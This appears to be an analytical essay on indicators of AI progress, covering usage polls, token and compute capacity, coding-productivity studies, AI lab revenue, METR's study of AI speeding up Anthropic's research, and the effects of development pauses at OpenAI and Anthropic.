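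Polls don't depend on companies' definitions of a user, but their results differ. In April, Ipsos announced that its March poll with Epoch AI had found that half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. In May, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put the figure at 65 per cent. Adoption is unlikely to have risen by 15 percentage points in two months. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about half of adults did not use chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. The pollsters may have counted different products as AI.

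Even polls from the same organisation can be hard to compare. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), 3,382 of 5,660 respondents, or 60 per cent before weighting, had used AI in the past week. The figure was lower in March, but Epoch AI had changed its pollster and its method of recruiting respondents, so the drop doesn't show that people stopped using AI. Epoch AI began a monthly tracker in October 2026 with a survey of 2,015 adults. *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in the questions may affect comparisons with the earlier polls.

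Surveys that repeat the same question are better evidence of a trend. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. NORC (2026), a research organisation, found that the share using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15 per cent in April 2025 to 21 per cent in November.

Estimates of adoption also depend heavily on whether a survey counts people or households. In a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57 per cent of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. The share of adults who had used it themselves could be much lower. If each of two adults in a household has an independent 35 per cent chance of having used AI, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them has.

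Adoption rates in business surveys also depend on whether firms are weighted by size. Suppose 90 firms have 10 employees each, 10 firms have 1,000 each, and only the large firms use AI. A survey that counts firms equally will report 10 per cent adoption, although 92 per cent of employees work for a firm that uses AI. Neither number measures how many of those employees use it.

The share of American employees using AI at work rose from 21 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in February 2026, according to Gallup polling reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13 per cent used it every day. Among employed people who use AI for work, 27 per cent said it had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21 per cent said it had created new ones, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*.

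### Tokens and the capacity to serve agents

Token counts reflect how heavily people use AI. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and Exponential View's estimate for all providers comes to about 5 billion a second. Both totals have been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

Most of these tokens are probably text that models read rather than write. If a typical request contains 8,000 tokens of input and produces 1,000 of output, Google's models write only about 130 million tokens a second. Agents widen the gap because they go back over their earlier work. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, adds 5,000 tokens at each step and sends the whole record to the model every time. The record ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has taken in

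5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.05 million tokens

An agent that took 40 steps instead of 20 would use about four times as many tokens, so token counts can grow much faster than the amount of work done.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. It based the estimate on chip sales and its own index of how well hardware runs AI models. On these figures, each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier.

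The difference probably comes largely from memory and software. A model first processes the input all at once, which mainly requires arithmetic, and then writes the output one token at a time. Memory speed usually limits this second stage, because for each token the chips must read the model's parameters and a cache of results for the conversation.

Long conversations add to the data that chips must read, according to Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The cache for an 8,000-token request takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, so a 128,000-token request needs about 4.5 gigabytes. When around 110 users have requests of that length at once, the chips must read as much data from the caches as from the model itself.

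Coding agents' sessions can exceed 100,000 tokens, according to *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test by Artificial Analysis that replays such sessions. A cache holds the earlier steps, so the model processes only the new input at each step. This saves arithmetic, but the chips still depend on memory. Long conversations can also fill the fastest memory, so operators move part of the cache to slower storage, as SemiAnalysis describes. Better memory and caching can therefore increase capacity for agents without more operations per second.

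Capacity falls sharply as requests get longer. Epoch AI estimated that the latest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. It also estimated in May 2026 that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model and request of fixed size. That rate is lower than November's figure for agents, and both are well below the tenfold growth in tokens processed. Providers can serve the extra tokens partly by using smaller, more efficient models. If demand for large models still outgrows supply, their prices should rise, and revenue could increase without a matching rise in use.

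### AI in research papers

The share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Epoch AI. In 6 per cent, researchers credited AI with a substantial contribution. About 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

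These percentages depend on honesty as well as use:

share acknowledging AI = share using AI × share of users who disclose it

If 40 per cent of mathematicians' papers involved AI in April and a tenth of those disclosed it, 4 per cent of their papers would acknowledge AI. If use then rose to 50 per cent and half of those papers disclosed it, the share would be 25 per cent. Acknowledgements would have risen about sixfold, although use had grown by only a quarter.

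Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that declared the use of AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using them, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). The rise in disclosed AI use in mathematics may therefore partly reflect mathematicians' greater willingness to admit it. Acknowledgements of a substantial contribution are more informative than simple declarations of use because they describe what AI did for the research.

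Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used changes in word frequencies to estimate how common AI-modified text was across 1.1 million papers. This method can detect AI-modified text even when no one disclosed it, but it can't detect a proof that AI found and a mathematician wrote up.

### Whether more use produces more output

Programming provides the best evidence of what people get from using AI, because software projects keep detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their completed pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose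 from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues' output to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which was clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

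The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't increase, but the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent as automated reviews replaced human ones. The study didn't measure what the additional code was worth. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so the result may be close to the best that firms could expect at the time.

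Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code grew about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. A forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's revenue from these sales would greatly overestimate the growth in the developers' output. The spending could still have been worthwhile for the company, since $856 for 44 pull requests is only about $19 each.

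In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect from writing code to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk of unrecorded AI use in the comparison group. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three successive generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

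| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The study's explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes, which limits the number of releases. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed for a release. Even if AI made the writing instantaneous, the same people could produce at most 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as many releases. Pull requests come in the middle of this process, so the doubling in pull requests at He and colleagues' company could correspond to a much smaller increase in finished software.

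More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. That fits the flat totals, but the falling success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The share of new apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, so if the number of new apps doubled, the number reaching 10 ratings would still have risen by about a third. Ratings also take time to accumulate, and the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the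 benefit.

A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI, but couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the later growth in output to better models, because early users of Claude Code became much more productive when Opus 4.5 came out. An earlier study, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, and that experienced programmers accounted for all of the gain. If models matter more than practice, estimates from 2024 and 2025 will understate the effect of current tools.

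### The dispute over revenue

Revenue is probably the hardest of these indicators to fake. A company can train a model for a benchmark or count people who try an agent once as users, but it can't keep revenue growing for long unless customers keep paying. Revenue also covers every paid use of AI and gives more weight to the uses that buyers value most. But some figures come from press reports, and a company can choose which month to annualise.

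Falling prices make revenue a less reliable measure of progress. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If competition forces a company to cut its price by 90 per cent and customers use six times as much, revenue falls by 40 per cent even though people are getting far more from AI. So far, revenue has grown despite lower prices because customers have used more tokens and moved to newer models. But free or very cheap AI could bring large benefits that don't appear in sales.

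Subsidies have the opposite effect, because a company can raise its revenue by selling below cost. There is some evidence that Anthropic isn't doing this on a large scale. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At an annual rate of $65 billion, its revenue would be about $16 billion a quarter. Since the spending includes training as well as serving customers, Anthropic can't have been selling tokens for less than the computing cost on average. It could still lose money on some products, such as a flat-rate subscription for someone who runs agents all day, or overall after salaries and other costs.

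Circular financing is harder to assess from outside. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue, but no outside customer has bought any AI. This inflates the cloud company's revenue, not the developer's. Investors in the developer, or start-ups they fund, would inflate the developer's revenue if they used the same money to buy its models. Figures on how many customers pay and how many renew would help distinguish such sales from independent demand.

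Revenue can keep growing after AI capabilities stop improving, because firms need months or years to adopt a new tool. You and Bye argue that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year in 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They also suggest that the 2026 surge could be temporary, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for many customers at once. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, then threefold in 2024.

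Revenue is also a poor way to compare companies' capabilities. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

To tell whether revenue growth comes from better models or wider adoption, it would help to separate spending by new customers from spending by existing ones, and to record which models each group uses. If customers who adopted AI years ago sharply increase their spending whenever a better model appears, slow diffusion can't fully explain the growth.

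## How the indicators move together

The main records differ in who can see them, how fast they grow and who controls the data.

| Record | Visible to outsiders? | Comparable? | Recent growth | Ceiling | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | partly, mostly as estimates | yes, within wide margins | 5× a year | chip supply | developers |
| Parameter count | for open-weight models | only like with like (total or active) | no steady trend | chip memory and speed | developers |
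| Pretraining loss | rarely | only on the same test data | falls 0.022 a year until February 2026, then 0.156 | unknown floor | developers |
| Modalities | yes | depends on the counting rule | almost none since 2023 | four on the usual list | developers |
| Public MCP tools | yes | not between counts | 36× in 13 months | none | code sites and marketplaces |
| Web requests from AI agents | on one network | misses agents that look like people | 18× in a year | none | Cloudflare |
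| Time horizon (50%) | for models METR tests | yes, on the same tasks | doubles every 131 days | about 16 hours on the January 2026 tasks | METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | yes | yes, roughly | 14 points a year | none while harder tests keep arriving | Epoch AI |
| Agents' success at work (2–4 hour tasks) | if companies publish it | not between companies | from 23% to 46% in seven months | 100% | developers |
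| Technical safety researchers | partly | depends on whom one counts | 21% a year | none | employers |
| Revenue | partly | roughly, as accounting differs | 7.5× a year in 2026 | customers' budgets | companies |
| US adults who have used ChatGPT | yes | if the question stays the same | from 34% to 44% in a year | 100% | pollsters |

Developers control most of the records closest to the causes of progress, such as compute and loss, while outsiders maintain the best records of performance. Anyone who wants to connect causes with results therefore has to combine rough estimates of the causes with measurements of performance. Connecting them is also difficult because almost everything in the table is improving at once.

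### Why rising series correlate

Suppose one quantity grows fivefold a year and another threefold, and neither has any effect on the other. After t years their logarithms are

ln x = ln x₀ + t × ln 5

ln y = ln y₀ + t × ln 3

Both are straight lines in t, so each is also a straight line in the other:

ln y = constant + (ln 3 / ln 5) × ln x = constant + 0.68 × ln x

The correlation between the logarithms of x and y is exactly 1. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this that a tenfold increase in x produces a 4.8-fold increase in y. Even if independent random errors typically move each series about a third above or below its trend, the correlation over five years is still about 0.97.

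A high correlation between, say, the number of MCP tools and Anthropic's revenue is therefore almost no evidence that one causes the other. A better test is to detrend the data, which means subtracting each series' own trend, and then check whether one series tends to be above its trend when the other is. After detrending, the correlation between the two artificial series would be close to zero.

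Detrending needs more data than most AI records provide. With 12 observations, the remaining correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Detrending can also hide a real effect. If compute drove revenue at a perfectly steady rate, subtracting the trends would remove all evidence of the relationship.

Breakpoints, where a trend's growth rate suddenly changes, also provide evidence. If compute drives capability, a sudden change in the growth of compute should lead to a change in the growth of capability. This evidence is strongest when only one possible cause changed at the time. Benchmark scores began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but Epoch AI points out that developers also scaled up inference compute and relied more on reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the cause can't be determined from the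 timing alone.

Comparing developers at the same date removes any trend they share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI also had more than twice Anthropic's revenue. Seven months later, Anthropic's revenue was about one and a half times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's lead in compute did not keep it ahead in revenue. This kind of comparison is limited because there are only a handful of leading developers, and they hire from each other and buy from the same suppliers.

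### Revenue and compute

Anthropic's recent finances are consistent with the idea that revenue pays for compute. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from around $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. Anthropic also agreed to rent one data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

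Spending can also come before revenue. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, although its annualised revenue in the middle of that year was about $13 billion. Investors covered the difference because they expected revenue to grow. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Compute limits revenue too, because a company can't sell tokens without the chips to produce them. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply. Revenue and compute therefore push each other up, and a forecaster who treated either as the sole cause would count part of the growth twice.

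A single training run costs little compared with these sums. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). At $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much revenue in five to nine days. Revenue matters more for the total stock of chips, which must also support experiments and serve customers.

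### Compute, loss and ability

The effect of compute on loss is the best-supported link because researchers can test it by experiment. They train small models on the same data with different amounts of compute and measure each model's loss. Patel and Han tested better data and better model designs in much the same way. The researchers choose what to change in such experiments, so a shared trend can't produce the result.

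The link between computing power and loss is much looser for whole companies, where more chips allow lower loss but don't guarantee it. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet its models' loss barely fell until early 2026.

Ability does not follow loss closely either, as o3 and GPT-4.5 showed. Anthropic's internal capability index and time horizons, which both measure ability, agree better with each other. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the model's score on the index to predict time horizons of about 40 hours for 50 per cent success and 6 hours for 80 per cent. METR's later result for 50 per cent was at least 16 hours, with an interval that includes 40. The chart that Naam reproduces puts the 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours.

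That was a fair test because Todd made the prediction beforehand. The prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 at 80 per cent, equivalent to about three points on the Epoch index. But both measures lean towards programming, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts success at other work.

Substitution can reverse the relation between an indicator and ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores four points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch index, with perhaps less than a quarter of the parameters. A forecaster who saw ability rise with size from GPT-1 through GPT-3 would have wrongly expected the smaller model to be less capable.

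Developers can trade parameters for training data, so training compute, which reflects both, is safer to track than either alone. But it doesn't show other substitutions, such as moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### From ability to use, income and data

A model that can read the screen can use its existing abilities in more places. Stein found that tools that control a browser or computer account for a growing share of downloads, which is consistent with demand for screen reading. But the timing alone isn't enough to separate the effect of screen reading from that of better reasoning or lower prices.

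Demirer and colleagues found that productivity jumped among existing Claude Code users when Opus 4.5 came out. These users had the same tool before and after, so wider adoption can't explain the jump, which makes it stronger evidence that model ability affects output. But software releases rose much less than the amount of code did, so use and revenue may not grow in proportion to ability.

Use produces income directly when customers pay by the token. It plausibly also supplies training data that improves the next model, but there is little public evidence for this part of the supposed cycle. Developers don't publish how much of their customers' activity goes into training or how much it improves the next model.

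Failures can also increase effort on alignment. The number of workweeks that OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI says this growth picked up significantly after its response to the attack on Hugging Face. The rate is far above the 21 per cent growth in technical researchers across the field.

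### AI's contribution to its own progress

The link with the greatest consequences for forecasts is the one from AI's ability back to AI research. METR studied it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build better AI still.)

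METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, so on that estimate AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

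#### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. Write the growth rate of progress from compute as c and from methods as s. If c stays the same and the total doubles, methods must advance at a rate of 2s + c, or 2 + c/s times as fast as before. When c is between half of s and equal to s, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.
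2. Discovering better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Methods that advance 2 to 3 times as fast then need 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

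Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls and interviews. Users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

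Code output shows a change in the same direction, but a smaller one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI used twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code would represent four times as much work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

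A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. According to OpenAI, researchers there said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff does as well as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. In Cotra's simple model, the answer about compute implies a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

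Neither number is close to ten. The answers may understate the effect, since a manager might value colleagues for reasons beyond the next three months, and researchers might have imagined falling back on older agents rather than on none. The companies could also differ. But the agreement between Cotra's tenfold and the staff's twelvefold figures doesn't confirm either, because one comes from a chain of rough assumptions and the other from an informal poll.

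#### The baseline and the missing evidence

The factor of 1.9 depends as much on growth before October 2025 as on growth after it. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. That is a reasonable explanation for gains Anthropic made while it was behind, but a weaker one for late 2026, when its Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on several standard tests.

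Including three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, on released models alone, one could still argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. If METR dated the internal models by the end of training and earlier ones by their release, and the gap between training and release was two months, it would have attributed 12 months of progress to 10 months and overstated the recent rate by a fifth.

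Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies a road map. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was steering METR towards a dramatic result.

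#### The reply from economists

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Naam, their analysis does not show how much of it came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball of OpenAI, reports similar doubts among researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who noted that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities.

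Growth accounting, a standard method in economics, makes the disagreement clearer:

g = a × ℓ + b × e + c × k + r

Here g is the growth rate of capability, and ℓ, e and k are the growth rates of staff, compute for experiments and training compute. The weights a, b and c reflect how much each input matters, and r is the growth these inputs don't explain. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but staff or compute for experiments may still have grown faster than before. If either did, less of g would be attributable to AI.

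Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which lends some support to the economists' argument. But this total includes chips that served paying customers, and Anthropic's sales were growing just as fast. Only the share used for research is relevant to the argument, and Anthropic hasn't published it. METR saw internal data on compute, so its attribution deserves more weight than an estimate based on published spending figures.

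The two explanations, greater spending and greater help from AI, also overlap. An AI agent that runs experiments all night uses chips that cost money. In METR's account, the agent's work counts as AI's contribution, while in an economist's it may count as a larger input of compute.

On balance, a substantial acceleration at Anthropic is credible, and AI probably contributed a good deal to it. The 80 per cent share is an informed judgement that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

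#### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an endless acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) describes the process as a loop of causes and effects. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities around it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

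Suppose that 10 per cent better AI makes researchers 6 per cent more productive, that each 1 per cent gain in productivity speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in the speed of discovery improves AI by 0.5 per cent. Each improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 times as large. An initial improvement of 10 per cent leads to another 1.5 per cent, then about 0.2 per cent, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.15), or about 11.8 per cent. If the product reached 1, each round of improvement would be as large as the one before and the process would sustain itself.

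By Wu's rough calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough for this but appears to be strengthening. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale. Both estimates predate METR's report, which should raise them. Cotra, by contrast, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

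Whether AI progress compounds depends on whether each gain in AI's ability raises research productivity by more than the using up of easy ideas lowers it. Anthropic's index could provide evidence, because compounding would make its line steeper again with each new generation of models, while a single steepening would suggest a one-off improvement in how research is done. Three internal models in four months are too few to tell these apart.

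Wu also distinguishes narrow ability at AI research from broad ability at economically valuable work. Feedback could be strong in the first and weak in the second, and the capability index would then speed up well before revenue or employment did.

### What OpenAI's restrictions on Astra changed

A pause helps separate causes because a company deliberately changes one input while most other trends continue. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, then still in development, was making rapid progress in hacking. It stopped some of the work until it met stricter security and monitoring rules. Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a temporary halt to particular stages of development. OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*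 (2026).

The allocation of GPUs (the chips used for AI) to Astra's class of models reportedly fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures are enough to work out how much the company's total changed. Let A be the number of GPUs that Astra's class had before the restrictions and B the number that the other classes had:

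0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra's class therefore started with about a quarter of the GPUs in the comparison. Compute for OpenAI's most advanced models fell by more than half, but its total compute fell by only about 2 per cent, so an observer who tracked only the total would hardly have noticed the pause.

The 85 per cent probably overstates how much compute OpenAI moved from one class to the other. The company's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, or 12 per cent a month, so the other classes would have gained chips anyway. Their gains should be compared with what they would have received without the restrictions, but no public record shows that.

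GPUs used for other models may contribute less to the frontier. Moving GPUs to older models could considerably slow the development of new abilities even if total compute stays the same, while moving them to experiments for Astra's successor might slow it very little. Measuring the effect on progress would require knowing what the GPUs were used for.

OpenAI restricted Astra because its abilities were growing quickly, so the pause was not a random experiment either. Fast progress was a cause of the pause as well as a possible result. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and soon afterwards released it with stronger safeguards. Agent use among OpenAI's own researchers kept rising from August to October. The restrictions delayed specific work, but the public data series show no lasting break.

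### How six weeks can become a few days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

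The ratio looks surprisingly low, but a simple calculation shows how it could arise. The delay to a given capability is roughly

delay = length of pause × share of progress that depends on the paused work × share of that progress lost

Suppose 30 per cent of progress over the period depends on the new pretraining run, and Anthropic makes up four fifths of the loss by using the chips and staff for other research. The delay is then 42 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 2.5 days. If Anthropic made up only half the loss, the delay would be 6.3 days. If all progress depended on the run and nothing could replace it, the delay would be the full 42 days. These shares are illustrative, not the forecasters' inputs.

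A later start also has advantages. If Anthropic's computing power grows fourfold a year, the company will have about 17 per cent more after a six-week delay. If it uses all the additional chips, a run that would have taken 100 days could take 85, recovering 15 of the 42 days lost. Researchers may also find better training methods while they wait.

Competitors matter as well, because the world first faces a dangerous capability when any company reaches it. If a rival is ahead, even a long pause at Anthropic may not change when that happens. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about who leads and how soon the capability will arrive. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project had already updated its timelines in November in response to METR's report.

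Rivals are also a poor control group for measuring the effect of a pause, because they respond to it. 80,000 Hours argues that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, which could speed those competitors up. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race. If so, a credible pause might slow them too. Either response would bias a comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI after the delay.

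Anthropic's other experiment affects the feedback from AI to research more directly. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its staff report that the latest internal model makes them twice as productive as Mythos 5 did. If they are right, going back to Mythos 5 would halve their effective labour. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, discovery would slow to 71 per cent of its normal rate, so a two-week wait would delay progress in methods by about four days. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the doubling took several generations of models and the self-reports are weak evidence. But the loss would recur with every new model, so over a year this rule could slow research more than the six-week delay.
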